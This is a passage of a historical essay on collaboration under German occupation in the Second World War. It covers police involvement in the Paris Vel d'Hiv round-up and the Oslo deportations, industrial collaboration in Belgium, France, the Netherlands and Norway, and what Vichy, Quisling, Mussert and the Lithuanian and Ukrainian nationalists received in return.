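Paris had a similar register. Under a German order, Jews in the city reported to their local police stations in October 1940. A police official, André Tulard, turned their declarations into an index of about 600,000 cards, sorted by name, address, occupation and nationality, according to Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022). The cards were blue for French Jews, orange for foreign Jews and beige for stateless Jews. In May 1941 the Paris police summoned 6,694 foreign Jewish men to have their "situation" examined. The 3,710 who came were sent straight to internment camps.

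By July 1942 the Germans wanted far more Jews arrested, and René Bousquet, the head of the Vichy police, agreed to deliver foreign Jews if his men could act on their own. The historian Laurent Joly told Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2021) that Bousquet was obsessed with the honour and independence of the French administration in the occupied zone. French policemen had made arrests alongside Germans in two round-ups in 1941, and Vichy had found it humiliating to see them under German supervision. No Germans took part in the round-up of 16 and 17 July, and even Theodor Dannecker, who ran the Gestapo's Jewish section in Paris, was out of town. Bousquet's professional pride might have given him a reason to refuse German orders, but it led him to take over the whole operation.

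The Paris police headquarters selected 27,400 cards. Its clerks worked carelessly, since 2,500 of the cards were for people already under arrest, according to a passage by Joly quoted in *Errements administratifs*, a text from the French association of history teachers (APHG). Another extract from his book, in APHG's *Une meurtrière mise en œuvre*, says the cards listed about 10,000 children under fifteen, most of them French citizens. Joly thinks the clerks can hardly have failed to notice this.

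About 4,500 police officers took part, according to Mémorial de la Shoah's *Commemoration of the Vel D'Hiv roundup of 16 and 17 July 1942*. Starting at about four in the morning, 1,600 teams, each with one man in plain clothes and one in uniform, went to the addresses on the cards. By three that afternoon they had arrested 11,363 people. They arrested only about 1,500 more on the second day, for a total of 12,884. About a hundred of those arrested survived.

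The authorities considered the operation a partial failure. Dannecker had wanted 20,000 people, according to the historian Serge Klarsfeld on the French history site PHDN, and the operation had targeted about 35,000, including children. Mémorial de la Shoah (2022) reports that the police carried out only 8,833 of the 27,400 arrest cards, or about 35 percent when people already in custody are excluded.

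Many people had received warnings, some from the Jewish communist resistance and some from individual policemen, but many families apparently thought the police would take only men, as before. The police arrested 5,802 women and 3,031 men. Some district chiefs did not give strict orders, and some officers let people slip away or said they would come back later.

Joly searched about 4,000 files from the postwar purge of the Paris police to find out how policemen had behaved, and found 150 that concerned the round-up and its aftermath. He told CNRS News in *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup* (2022) that the police arrested 27 percent of the foreign Jews on their lists in the centre of Paris, 36 percent in the outer districts and 42 percent in the suburbs. The police alone do not explain these differences, because officers depended on the *concierges*, the caretakers who knew every tenant. Some caretakers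 claimed that a family had left, while others urged the police to search harder. But about two thirds of the cards came back without an arrest, so a policeman who reported that nobody was at home would hardly have stood out.

### Oslo, autumn 1942

The Norwegian police began by confiscating Jews' radios on German orders in May 1940, before Quisling's party, NS, had any share in the government, according to Mendelsohn in *Actions Against the Jews in Norway During the War*. In January 1942 the Ministry of Justice ordered Jews to have their papers stamped with a J at the nearest police station. Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II* reports that the rubber stamps cost 469 kroner. Somebody had to authorise the bill and pay it through the central bank, and somebody else had to post the stamps to every police and sheriff's department in the country. In February Jews had to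 fill in a questionnaire.

The state police, a small force formed in 1941 and made up almost entirely of NS members, was mainly responsible for the arrests. Knut Rød, who ran its Oslo section, had a law degree and had worked for the police since the 1920s. He joined NS in January 1941. On 26 October 1942 the police set out to arrest every Jewish man over fifteen, but they caught only about half of those in Oslo because many had gone into hiding.

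A month later they came for everyone else. Rød had about a day to prepare. He formed 100 squads, gave each a list of four addresses, and requisitioned 100 taxis, about half the city's total. By the afternoon of 26 November, 532 people were on the German ship *Donau*, bound for Auschwitz. Fewer than ten survived.

Rød stood trial twice, and both courts acquitted him, the second unanimously in 1948. He got his police job back in 1950. His lawyers argued that he had been secretly helping the resistance and could not have refused orders without losing his cover and risking arrest himself. They also said that he had done only technical police work, and more humanely than the Germans would have. According to *A Norwegian Grey Zone*, an article on the case, he was cleared because he had helped Milorg, the military resistance.

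Rød probably passed information to resisters in the police. But nobody produced credible evidence that he had warned any Jews, and the resistance learned of the November operation only late the evening before. Johan Cappelen, the professional judge at the first trial, dissented, seeing no sign that Rød's resistance work was so important, or so closely tied to his post, that it could justify leading the arrests.

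Rød's conduct after the *Donau* sailed also counts against him. A constable had suggested moving Jewish hospital patients to a guarded ward because so many were escaping. Rød sent the proposal up to the head of the state police and argued for it, complaining that doctors' objections had made the escapes impossible to prevent. *Jødene som ble innlagt i sykehus for å unngå deportasjon*, a Norwegian study of Jews who went into hospital to avoid deportation, quotes him on this. He had little need to supply reasons for the proposal, even if he felt he had to forward a subordinate's idea.

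### The reasons officials gave

Officials in all these countries said they had been obeying the law. The Hague Regulations required an occupier to respect existing laws as far as possible, and most orders reached a policeman through his own ministry in the usual form. This is a fair defence for a constable, at least in the early stages. It is weaker for the Dutch secretaries-general, who had used the same rules to object to the first anti-Jewish measures and so knew the measures were legally doubtful. Franck wrote in 1942 that high officials in France "did not stop to discuss whether the new order was bad or good". He opposed Vichy, but Bousquet's negotiations fit his description.

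Policemen also said that they had followed their own superiors, and events in France support this. In early September 1942, after the bishops had protested, Pétain and Laval suspended large-scale arrests. The Germans had thirty trains available for October and could not use any of them. The Germans still wanted to deport Jews, and the French police had mostly the same men as in July and the same card index. The main change was in what the Vichy government would order. This suggests that the July round-up could work even if few of the policemen hated Jews, and that few of them would have continued without orders, though it does not excuse those who made the arrests.

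Others said that a worse man would have taken their place. Whether that justified staying is part of the argument over shielding the population. Replacements were often more fanatical, as the Dutch special units were, but they were not always more effective. By Joly's figures, French police cooperation delivered nearly 26,000 Jews in two months in the summer of 1942. After Vichy drew back in the summer of 1943, the Gestapo took over the hunt and stopped sparing French citizens, yet it deported only 23,300 people in a year. Many Jews had gone into hiding by then, but the Germans also had too few men to match an experienced police force with a complete address list.

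The smallness of each step is the most believable of these explanations for office staff. An official in the Norwegian ministry could order rubber stamps in 1942 without having to picture a deportation ship. The explanation is less convincing for the police who came to the door, because a Paris officer who took a mother and three children from their flat at five in the morning could see what he was doing, even if he did not know where they were going. The earlier steps still helped him do it, since other people's paperwork had already supplied the name, the floor and the number of children.

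### Refusals and what they cost

Norway's Supreme Court resigned in December 1940 after Terboven, the German commissioner, told the judges that they had no right to review his decrees. They answered that they could not stay in office on those terms. NS lawyers replaced them, and the chief justice, Paal Berg, went on to lead the civilian resistance. Norwegians could see from the resignations that their highest judges considered the new regime unlawful, whereas Dutch officials had seen their own highest judges sign the declaration of descent two months earlier.

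That example helped some kinds of resistance more than others. Norwegian policemen still arrested Jews two years later, and about 35 percent of the Jews in Norway died, a larger share than in France.

The Norwegian teachers who refused to join Quisling's compulsory union in February 1942 were in a better position to refuse than the police. They copied out the same short text, which had circulated secretly beforehand, so each of them could expect thousands of others to send it too. Parents supported them, and the government could not dismiss most of the country's teachers and keep the schools open. Even so, hundreds of them ended up doing forced labour in the far north. A policeman whom Rød called out on the night of 25 November had a few hours' notice and could not know what his colleagues would do.

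Hospital staff in Oslo resisted more quietly. The state police ordered hospitals to lock up Jewish patients' clothes and to give notice before discharging them. Some wards kept these patients, without discharging them, until their escape to Sweden was ready. The staff then waited several hours before telephoning the police. When the police questioned the head nurse of the surgical department at Ullevål hospital about two escapes, she replied that the hospital was not a prison. Of 43 patients for whom doctors had to fill in a special police form, 24 reached Sweden, and the police took 12 from their beds to be deported to their deaths. Doctors had an advantage over policemen because they could refuse on medical grounds, and the police found it hard to tell who was really ill.

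The motives of the head of Aker hospital, an NS member, are less clear. He told the police that asking patients whether they were Jewish would be useless, and sent them lists of all his patients to sort through themselves. He may have been obstructing the police, but according to the study, he was more likely trying to help them.

The closest comparison is within Belgium, where Antwerp and Brussels were under the same military government. In June 1942 the mayors of the Brussels area refused to hand out the yellow star, and that summer they kept their police out of the round-ups. The Germans distributed the stars and made the arrests themselves. Antwerp's city administration handed out the stars, and in August its police closed off streets for a German raid. When a second raid failed because news of it had leaked, the Germans reportedly threatened to send policemen to the Breendonk prison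 camp. On the night of 28 August the Antwerp police arrested more than 1,200 Jews on their own. EHRI finds that most of the roughly 4,300 Jews whom the Belgian authorities and police helped to deport came from Antwerp.

By the usual estimates, the Germans deported about two thirds of Antwerp's Jews and a little over a third of those in Brussels. Police conduct explains only part of the difference, since Antwerp also had a stronger anti-Jewish movement and it was easier to disappear in Brussels. But a Brussels constable did not need to be brave in August 1942, because the mayors had already refused for him. The mayors had not opposed the Germans consistently. The Brussels municipalities had registered their Jewish residents in 1940, as municipalities elsewhere did, but this did not prevent the mayors from refusing a later step.

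The mayors were not punished for refusing, at least at first. Other people who refused on their own behalf also lost less than one might expect. Jules Basdevant, the legal adviser at the French foreign ministry, resigned in protest at Vichy's policy in 1941 and survived the war. Refusing became more dangerous later. In March 1943 the Germans sent about a dozen military policemen from Grootegast, in the northern Netherlands, to the Vught concentration camp because they would not arrest Jews.

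In Norway, the police officer Gunnar Eilifsen refused in August 1943 to order his men to arrest young women who had not reported for labour service. The authorities shot him, and Quisling's government then passed a law to make the sentence legal. On the day of the execution, the Germans arrested several hundred policemen and demanded a declaration of loyalty. About 270 who refused were sent to the Stutthof concentration camp, and some of them may have helped to arrest Jews the autumn before. Rød's claim that he had risked arrest would be easier to accept for August 1943 than for November 1942, when no Norwegian policeman had yet died for refusing an order.

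## Firms that worked for the occupier

Germany bought much of what it took from western Europe. Factories that had supplied French, Dutch or Belgian customers before the war filled German orders instead, usually under the same managers.

France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, according to estimates in Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*. By 1943, half the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its production. Countries that Germany occupied or influenced made or paid for about a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials.

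*The Baron de Launoit* (Gillingham, 1974) estimates that Belgian industry produced about 65 billion francs' worth of goods for German buyers, more than the Belgian state spent in the same period. *Industrial Collaboration in Nazi-Occupied Europe* (Frøland, Ingulstad and Scherner, 2016) reports that Norway had less industry but could supply aluminium, nickel, molybdenum and fish, all of which Germany badly needed.

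### How Germany bought

Frøland and colleagues distinguish three ways of exploiting an occupied economy. *Plundering* meant taking goods, which the Germans did much more in eastern Europe than in the west. In *mustering*, they made the occupied country pay for its own occupation and used the money to outbid local firms for workers, food and materials. *Coopting* meant working through local authorities and companies, which required the Germans to leave some resources for civilian production. The German military governor in France condemned "Polish methods" because they got in the way of economic collaboration.

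German manufacturers with more orders than they could fill often passed some to firms in the occupied countries, where German procurement offices arranged the contracts. Much of the building work went through the Organisation Todt, the regime's paramilitary construction organisation. German contractors working for it helped draft contracts, controlled prices and profits, and supervised local subcontractors.

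Exports were settled through *clearing*, a system of trade without gold or foreign currency. If a mill in Ghent sold cloth to a buyer in Cologne, the buyer paid Reichsmarks into an account in Germany. Belgium could buy little with them, so they piled up in the account. The Belgian authorities paid the mill in newly created francs, so its owner did not have to worry about whether Germany would ever settle its debt. Scherner and White report that paying exporters in full became standard in France, Belgium and, until 1941, the Netherlands. The rest of the population bore the cost through rising prices.

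### The manager's choice

Klemann's *'Belangrijke gebeurtenissen vonden niet plaats...'. De Nederlandse industrie 1938-1948* describes two Germans who arrived in the Netherlands in June 1940, one to seize its leather stocks and the other, an army officer, to have Dutch factories make army boots from them. Hermann Göring had ordered as much raw material as possible out of the occupied countries, while Seyss-Inquart, the German commissioner, wanted Dutch industry to process its stocks for Germany. Göring gave way, and firms could keep enough materials for six months.

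A Dutch manager therefore had good reason to want German orders. If his factory made leather into boots before it left the country, his workers at least stayed employed. Dutch imports of industrial raw materials fell by 80 percent between 1938 and 1943, so a factory that refused German work would probably have run short of materials sooner.

Managers also feared that the Germans would close the factory, take its machines, put in an administrator or send its workers to Germany. Belgian producers often said that the Germans would seize whatever producers refused to sell. Gillingham thinks this claim greatly exaggerates German power. The military government in Belgium and northern France never had more than a thousand officials, too few to run Belgian industry without Belgian managers. But it could make an example of one factory or cut off its coal supply, so a manager who refused alone was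 in far more danger than if all of Belgian industry had refused.

### The Galopin committee

Belgian business leaders tried to act together. Alexandre Galopin headed the Société Générale, a holding company that controlled 25 to 30 percent of Belgium's coal mines and 48 percent of its iron and steel production. A German report called him the uncrowned king of Belgium. On 15 May 1940, five days into the German invasion, he said that it would be necessary to keep things running and reach "a certain understanding" with the Germans. The government gave him a vague mandate before it left Brussels. He formed a committee of businessmen to work out a common policy, as the historian Patrick Nefors describes in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*.

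The committee had no legal power, but it had authority because its members represented every major industrial and financial interest. In a note of 15 July 1940, Galopin set out what became known as the Galopin doctrine. Belgian industry would produce for Germany so that the country could pay for food imports and its workers would not be deported, as many had been in 1916. Firms were not to do this for profit or make weapons or ammunition.

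The ban on weapons was narrow. The Germans put the arms factory FN, at Herstal near Liège, under their own administration, while other firms delayed orders for semi-military goods. Galopin openly admitted that in a total war crude steel could be as useful to the enemy as guns. He said he had to draw the line somewhere, and that making weapons would offend the workers' sense of honour. According to Nefors, Galopin was at least partly sincere about wanting to feed the population and protect its workers, but he also wanted to bring the Belgian economy through the war without fundamental changes.

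The committee reconsidered its policy in 1941 and 1942, as Germany's prospects changed. The Belgian government in London had at first approved of the policy, but from 1942 it gave more weight to solidarity with the Allies. By then the original reasons for producing were also weakening. Luyten (2019) finds that the only argument that lasted was that Belgian industry had to protect its competitive position.

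The economist Fernand Baudhuin, who had attended many of the committee's meetings, defended the policy in a book published in 1945. Gillingham disputes each of his arguments. Belgium received almost no food from Germany in return for its goods and lived mainly on what it grew. Baudhuin himself had argued in August 1939 that the country could feed itself in an emergency. By 1941 rations were down to about 1,300 calories a day, and hungry workers went on strike.

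The defence that firms were protecting their workers is harder to dismiss. Gillingham points out that until late 1943 no single German authority could exempt workers from deportation in exchange for more production. Deportations and production both rose until the end of that year. The policy therefore did not protect Belgian workers as a whole, but a steelworker in a busy factory may still have been less likely to be deported than an unemployed man.

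Baudhuin also argued that the Germans had forced firms to produce. Gillingham answers that Belgian deliveries rose from about 1.07 billion Reichsmarks in 1941 to 1.25 billion in 1942 and 1.26 billion in 1943, while Germany's ability to coerce was shrinking. (His article prints these figures a thousand times too large, evidently by mistake.) But the increase in 1943 was less than 1 percent, and pressure on firms had grown in one respect. In October 1942 the Germans began conscripting Belgians to work in Germany, which affected about 200,000 people. Nefors reports that Hermann Röchling, who oversaw Belgian steel production, openly blackmailed firms with the threat of conscription. The deportations showed that production had not kept Belgian workers at home, but they also gave managers a stronger reason to keep producing.

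### Ford and Renault in France

Ford SAF, the French subsidiary of the American carmaker Ford, made trucks and engine parts for the French military before the defeat, then supplied the German army from 1940 until the liberation. The historians Horn and Imlay trace how it thrived while facing conflicting demands from French, German and American authorities. Its head, Maurice Dollfus, had a new factory at Poissy, near Paris, and a parent company in the United States, which stayed neutral until December 1941. He also had to deal with Ford's German company in Cologne, because the occupiers wanted it to coordinate the Ford plants in western Europe. Supplying trucks himself gave him a better chance of keeping Cologne from running his factory.

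After the war, Ford SAF claimed that it had deliberately built fewer vehicles than it could have. Low output would not prove this, because British bombing in 1942, shortages of steel and coal, and the loss of workers to Germany would also have reduced production. Managers knew far more than any German inspector about what their factory could do, so if they blamed a missed target on late parts, he would often have had trouble proving them wrong. This made it easier to work slowly, and it makes the company's claim hard to check now.

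Firms could also work slowly out of self-interest rather than patriotism. Until about 1942, French carmakers and the Germans both wanted busy factories, but then their interests began to diverge. A carmaker who expected Germany to lose might have wanted to save steel and machines for peacetime and give the British less reason to bomb his factory. He might also have wanted evidence for his defence in case a French court tried him for collaboration.

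Renault, a much larger company, built more than 30,000 vehicles for Germany by the usual count. In the summer of 1940 the Germans demanded that it repair captured French tanks. According to the company's defenders, its managers resisted, and the Germans took over the workshops and did the repairs themselves. If so, the managers' refusal kept them out of the work but did not stop the German army from getting the tanks.

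Some French business leaders may have needed little persuading to work with the Germans. Franck thought that years of contact through international cartels had taught them to admire German organisation and favour a Europe united under German leadership. A friend of his attended a meeting of the railway rolling stock cartel in Germany during the Czech crisis of 1938. After the members reached agreement, the friend suggested that they offer to solve the Sudeten problem too, and everyone applauded. Franck was a hostile observer, though, and business leaders could like cartels without wanting Hitler to win. Lemmes, who studied French construction companies, found that businesses driven by real collaborationism were as rare as those that truly resisted. The great majority accommodated themselves to the occupation in some way.

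### Building for the Germans in Norway

Construction firms could make a great deal of money from German contracts, but they were freer than carmakers to refuse them. They owned less that the Germans could seize, and they did not need a contract to stop the Germans from dismantling a factory.

The German garrison in Norway was equal to about a tenth of the population. It wanted far more barracks, roads and fortifications along the country's long coastline than the Norwegian economy could provide. Terboven, the German commissioner, tried to keep some balance between supply and demand, and complained that the army ordered whatever it liked because it could make the Norwegians pay. Norwegians came to call the men who got rich from this work "barracks barons".

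Science Norway's *Norwegian industry complied with German war efforts* (2013) also gives profit as a motive in the aluminium industry. Germany needed the metal for the war, and Norwegian companies wanted to make money, so industrialists chose to help the Germans build new plants, including one at Glomfjord in the north.

Some of the building work depended on forced labour. By the usual estimates, Germany brought about 100,000 Soviet prisoners of war to Norway, and more than 13,000 of them died there. Many worked on roads, fortifications and the railway through Nordland, in northern Norway. The Organisation Todt and German contractors ran much of this work, but Norwegian firms and the state railway company also took part in projects that used prisoners. A firm that sought more work after seeing how the prisoners lived is harder to excuse than one that already had a contract when they arrived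 and might have found it difficult to withdraw.

### Profits and investment

Klemann finds that Dutch industry made high profits in the first years of the occupation, but that German orders contributed little to them. Firms that took those orders mainly to get rich were therefore probably disappointed. From 1942, German exploitation and strict price controls put pressure on profits. Official accounts probably understate what some owners earned, because firms sold goods on the black market and kept those profits off the books.

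High profits could also be misleading. In 1938, the directors of the Dutch chocolate maker Droste foresaw a war and stocked up on cocoa. Under the occupation, the company had to sell Germany beans valued in its books at 166,000 guilders. It received 260,000, a gain of 57 percent, but could not buy more beans. Cotton manufacturers were also paid well and had the same problem. By the end of 1940, two thirds of the country's raw cotton and cotton yarn had gone to Germany, mostly as cloth.

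Firms had plenty of orders early in the occupation and had to adapt to new conditions, so they expanded and modernised, which brought them more lasting gains. Klemann concludes that Dutch industrial capacity was larger in 1945 than in 1940, despite German confiscations and war damage. He quotes a Dutch shipyard's report on 1944, which said that no important events had taken place. Scherner and White agree that German demand helped to create new industries, but stress that for the occupied countries as a whole, the costs of occupation far outweighed such benefits.

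These findings suggest that many manufacturers cared less about the profit on a German order than about keeping their plant, staff and customers until the war ended. That would also explain why Galopin's committee could tell firms not to work for profit and still have them produce for Germany. Luyten finds that changes in Belgian labour relations let employers hold down wage costs and pass some of the cost of the policy on to workers.

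### Why refusing looked pointless

Managers could also tell themselves that someone else would fill the order. Suppose ten mills can each weave 100 tonnes of cloth a month, and the Germans want 600 tonnes. Even if four mills refuse, the other six can fill the order. The first mill to refuse may therefore lose its coal and workers without affecting the German army.

The excuse that others would do the work is strongest when there is spare capacity, as in 1940, when many factories stood idle. If the Germans want 1,200 tonnes and twelve mills can each make 100, every mill that refuses reduces their supply by 100 tonnes, unless they can give its coal and workers to a rival with machines to spare. The excuse therefore became weaker as German demand grew, though many managers went on using it.

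Galopin had a rival ready to replace him, Baron de Launoit, who had turned a family match business into Belgium's second-largest financial and industrial group. By one estimate, the group controlled 35 percent of the country's steel. In the summer of 1940, German interest groups looked for junior partners in Belgium, and de Launoit was open to far-reaching cooperation. His steel company Ougrée-Marihaye signed an agreement with the German firm Otto Wolff, but it was to take effect only after a peace treaty, so it never did. Gillingham thinks the episode mattered little to what Belgium supplied to Germany, but that a lasting partnership would have shifted financial power within Belgium whoever won the war. In 1940, Galopin could not be sure that the partnership would fail.

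A common rule could protect firms from this kind of competition. If all the steel companies refused to make shells, none had to fear losing the contract to another. The Norwegian teachers had protected each other in a similar way. But the committee set a common rule of refusal only for weapons, and its policy for nearly everything else was that firms should produce.

According to Luyten, heavy industry generally followed the Galopin doctrine, but textile and construction firms did not, and were usually more willing to work for Germany. Textile manufacturers were often small, and many in Flanders sympathised with the occupier's aims. Raw materials were also especially scarce, and a collaborator headed the office that distributed them. A manufacturer who wanted to refuse German work had no powerful holding company behind him and could lose his wool to a competitor. Some competitors were German,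 such as the uniform maker Reitz, which set up in Belgium and competed with local firms for workers as well as business.

### Firms after the liberation

Verhoeyen, a Belgian historian whose work Luyten discusses, suspected that Galopin's committee had wanted a common policy partly because it would be difficult to prosecute all the employers after the war if they had all done the same thing. Galopin did not live to see whether the policy protected them, because pro-German gunmen killed him in February 1944.

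Solidarity among employers seems to have protected them after the war. Belgian law made it a crime to sell arms to the enemy or to trade with him for enrichment. Luyten finds that military prosecutors, contrary to the usual view, took economic collaboration seriously, but that this solidarity hindered them. They mostly punished businessmen who had broken with the consensus in their industry, started new activities or grown strongly during the occupation, so a firm that had sent Germany steel throughout the war could be safer than a newcomer that had sent much less.

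Governments also needed the factories for exports and rebuilding, and a criminal investigation could put a company's assets under state control. Belgian employers could argue that they would lose business to France or the Netherlands if those countries were more lenient. The chief military prosecutor, Walter Ganshof van der Meersch, answered in 1946 that the French case was different. French law made prosecution harder, and the French government had encouraged economic collaboration, while the Belgian government in London had urged restraint.

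In France the outcome varied greatly from company to company. Louis Renault was arrested in September 1944 and died the next month, before he could be tried. The government nationalised his company in January 1945. A court convicted the truck maker Marius Berliet in 1946, but his family got the business back a few years later. Ford's French company stayed in private hands, and around 1950 François Lehideux, who had been Vichy's minister of industrial production, became its head. French committees also confiscated illicit profits, without having to prove that anyone had wanted Germany to win.

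Andersen (2008) describes a Danish multinational that the United States blacklisted during the war, and argues that a company with the right strategy could hide its support for the Axis powers. Scherner and White write that the good profits of firms in Denmark were hushed up after the war because they did not fit the belief that everyone had suffered.

Individuals usually had less protection than firms. A French firing squad shot the writer Robert Brasillach in February 1945 for his published work, but no leading French industrialist was executed for supplying the Germans. Norwegian courts punished members of Quisling's party for membership alone. A contractor who had built German barracks, however, could argue that he had only carried on his trade, and the court had to decide whether he had sought the work.

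## What collaborators received in return

A contractor who built barracks for the Germans was paid when the work was done. Governments and political parties usually wanted something larger, such as a peace treaty or a state of their own, which Germany could put off until after the war. Most of them had done what Germany wanted long before they learned what they would get in return.

### Vichy's bargain

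The armistice obliged France to pay for the German troops on its soil but did not specify the amount. In the summer of 1940 the Germans set it at 20 million Reichsmarks a day, far more than the troops cost. They also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about half, so France owed 400 million francs a day. French negotiators reported that when they protested, Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, told them Germany would spend the money in France and could buy the whole country with it.

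Oosterlinck (2023) puts the payments at between 19.5 and 55.5 percent of French national output, depending on the year. The peak came in 1943, according to *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly of research by Occhino, Oosterlinck and White. Their 2006 paper, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, estimated that the burden was equivalent to the French consuming 16 percent less for twenty years. The loss of workers to Germany and the controls on wages and prices added to that burden.

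Germany had considered its own reparations after the First World War ruinous. Between 1923 and 1931 it paid the equivalent of 83 percent of one year's output, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), and France paid much more in four years. The three economists conclude that France's payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

The magazine also says that France voluntarily handed over far more than the armistice required, because its leaders expected Britain to give up soon and wanted Germany's favour. "Voluntarily" seems too strong, since French negotiators had protested against the charges. But the governor of the Bank of France, Yves Bréart de Boisanger, said that on financial grounds alone he would soon have demanded an end to the payments. He kept them going because he thought France and Germany had to be reconciled.

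In May 1941 Germany cut Vichy's occupation charge to 300 million francs a day. The cut cost Germany little, because it already had more francs than it could spend and France had offered it shares in Polish and Balkan companies. The Germans also eased traffic across the demarcation line. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told parliament that goods could generally pass, people could cross if a close relative was seriously ill, and families could send plain postcards (*Earlier Messages*, a New Zealand newspaper's printing of his speech).

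Darlan was negotiating for more. In *Vice Premier Darlan's Broadcast to the French People* (1941), he assured listeners on 23 May that Hitler had not asked him for the fleet, any colony or a declaration of war. Four days later he signed the Paris Protocols, which covered the bases in Syria and Africa. According to Defense Media Network's *The Failure of Collaboration*, a further clause was meant to give Vichy a justification if it declared war on Britain and America. In return, Germany was to send home 6,800 skilled workers from the prison camps, confirm the lower charges and ease travel between the zones.

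The protocols never came into force, and historians disagree about how far Darlan himself backed away from them. But Vichy had already let German aircraft use the Syrian airfields. British and Free French troops responded by invading Syria in June, and by mid-July Vichy had lost the territory without getting the agreement it wanted.

### Prisoners for workers

Most French families cared above all about the prisoners of war. Germany had captured about 1.8 million French soldiers in 1940, and more than 900,000 were still in Germany in 1944, by the usual estimates. Germany had released several hundred thousand in the first eighteen months, many of them older veterans, sick men or men with useful skills.

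In June 1942 Laval announced an exchange called the *relève* ("relief"), under which French workers would volunteer for German factories and prisoners would come home in their place. Each prisoner's release required three skilled workers, and unskilled volunteers did not count, though many listeners assumed that one worker would free one prisoner. Around 90,000 prisoners returned under the scheme. Too few workers volunteered, so Vichy turned to compulsion. By the end of the war, about 600,000 French workers had gone to Germany or into forced work in French mines and industries, according to *Civilian Agency Records*, a guide to American government archives.

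The exchange meant a great deal to the family of a returning prisoner. But each release left Germany with one fewer prisoner to bargain with, so it had good reason to release them slowly. In May 1941 the Times of London, in a summary printed in New Zealand as *New Agreement*, told the French that Germany was offering to shorten their sons' temporary captivity in return for help with the lasting enslavement of their country.

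Vichy also lost the southern zone, which Germany occupied on 11 November 1942, three days after the Allies landed in North Africa. The armistice had left the zone unoccupied and allowed Vichy an army of 100,000 men. Within three weeks the Germans had disbanded the army, and French sailors had sunk their own fleet at Toulon to keep the Germans from seizing it. In December Germany raised the amount France paid for the occupation to 500 million francs a day.

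Hitler could argue that France had broken the armistice first, because Darlan had just ordered French troops in North Africa to stop fighting the Allies. But two years of collaboration had not earned Vichy enough trust to keep its territory once the Germans felt threatened there.

France may still have paid somewhat less than it would have under a German governor. The political scientist Peter Liberman calculated that Germany took a larger share of national income from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway than from France. Those countries differed from France in many other ways, but the figures are consistent with Vichy's cooperation having had some economic benefit.

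### Quisling and Mussert

Quisling and Mussert wanted Germany to win, so they might have expected better treatment than Pétain. Both asked for it early. On 25 October 1940 Quisling proposed a "Greater Nordic League" in a memorandum on relations between Norway and Germany (Henningsen 2026, *Der Prozess gegen Vidkun Quisling*). That December he agreed to recruit Norwegians for the SS, believing that Germany would have no reason to annex a country that fought beside it.

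Himmler came to Oslo early in 1941 to oversee recruiting. According to *Norway the Terror Begins*, a Time report from the period, he told Norwegians that they could not hope for freedom even after a German victory, because Germany wanted the country's supplies and hydroelectric power. Time was hostile to Germany and may have made his words harsher, but the terms Germany later offered were not much more generous.

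When Quisling became minister president in February 1942, he received responsibility for only parts of the civil administration, according to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal Vidkun Quisling government in Oslo 1942-1945*. Terboven had put him in office after failing to win broader support for a collaborationist government, as *Norway under German Occupation* describes. Quisling went to Berlin that month to ask for a peace treaty. Norway was formally still at war with Germany, and without a treaty his government was just part of the occupation. In August, after teachers and clergy had defied Quisling, Hitler postponed all talks until the end of the war and forbade Quisling to write to him directly.

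Mussert's plans were grander. In a memorandum of 27 August 1940, he asked Hitler for a Greater Netherlands led by his party, covering the Netherlands, all of Belgium and part of northern France, according to de Jonge's *Mussert, Anton Adriaan*. The French speakers would have to leave. The state would belong to a league of Germanic states under German leadership, so even his own proposal stopped short of full independence.

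The Germans encouraged Mussert when they could do so without conceding anything. In May 1942, Seyss-Inquart gave him a book for his forty-eighth birthday, weighing at least 15 kilos, of documents on four centuries of ties between the Netherlands and the Reich. Mussert still hoped to lead a Dutch government and must have felt encouraged, according to tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *German Birthday Gift*. Within months he had dropped his goal of a Greater Netherlands under German pressure. Hitler later named him "leader of the Dutch people", which the Flemish magazine Streven calls an empty title.

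### Governments declared in June 1941

Nationalists in Ukraine and Lithuania tried to avoid having to ask the Germans for self-rule. They planned to declare their own governments as the Soviets fled and have the Germans accept them afterward.

In Lithuania, the Lithuanian Activist Front, an underground movement based in Berlin, rose against the Soviets as the invasion began. The Soviets had deported about 20,000 people a week earlier, and many Lithuanians joined in. On 23 June the rebels announced a provisional government in Kaunas. The Germans kept its intended prime minister, Kazys Škirpa, in Berlin, so Juozas Ambrazevičius took his place.

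The German authorities ignored these ministers for six weeks rather than arresting them, then dissolved the government on 5 August and banned the Front in September. In the meantime, the ministers had issued rules restricting the rights of Jews, and a Lithuanian battalion formed under them had begun to take part in mass shootings. Germany kept the battalion and the local administration. By early 1944, about 900 German civil officials were supervising some 20,000 Lithuanian ones, so Germany had the staff a client state would have provided without having to recognise one.

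In Lwów, Yaroslav Stetsko proclaimed a Ukrainian state on 30 June, hours after the Germans arrived. In it he promised close cooperation with Hitler's Germany. Stetsko belonged to Stepan Bandera's wing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists, the more radical one. When Stetsko and Bandera refused to withdraw the proclamation, the Germans arrested them and later held them in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. In August Hitler attached the region around Lwów to Frank's territory in Poland, and he gave most of the rest of occupied Ukraine to a German commissioner, Erich Koch, who openly despised Ukrainians.

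Hitler had broken no promise to either movement. German military intelligence had trained some of Bandera's followers, and they took this as a sign that Germany would accept a Ukrainian government. But Hitler wanted Ukrainian land for German settlers, and such a government would have been in the way.

In Poland, too, the Germans rebuffed even eager collaborators. Władysław Studnicki, a writer who had argued for an alliance with Germany before the war, proposed in the winter of 1939–40 that the Germans let Poland raise an army against the Soviet Union. When he went to Berlin to make his case, they detained him.

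### Concessions from a losing army

Germany became more generous when it was short of men. In September 1943, with Italy out of the war, Hitler finally promised that Norway would be free after a German victory. In February 1944 the Germans let General Povilas Plechavičius raise a Lithuanian force that was to serve only inside Lithuania, under Lithuanian officers. About 20,000 men volunteered, although an attempt to form a Lithuanian SS legion the year before had failed. Even the Lithuanian underground supported the new force. That spring the Germans tried to use the men elsewhere. When the Lithuanians refused, the Germans arrested the general, shot some of his soldiers and broke up the force. That autumn the Germans released Bandera and Stetsko, hoping for Ukrainian help against the Red Army.

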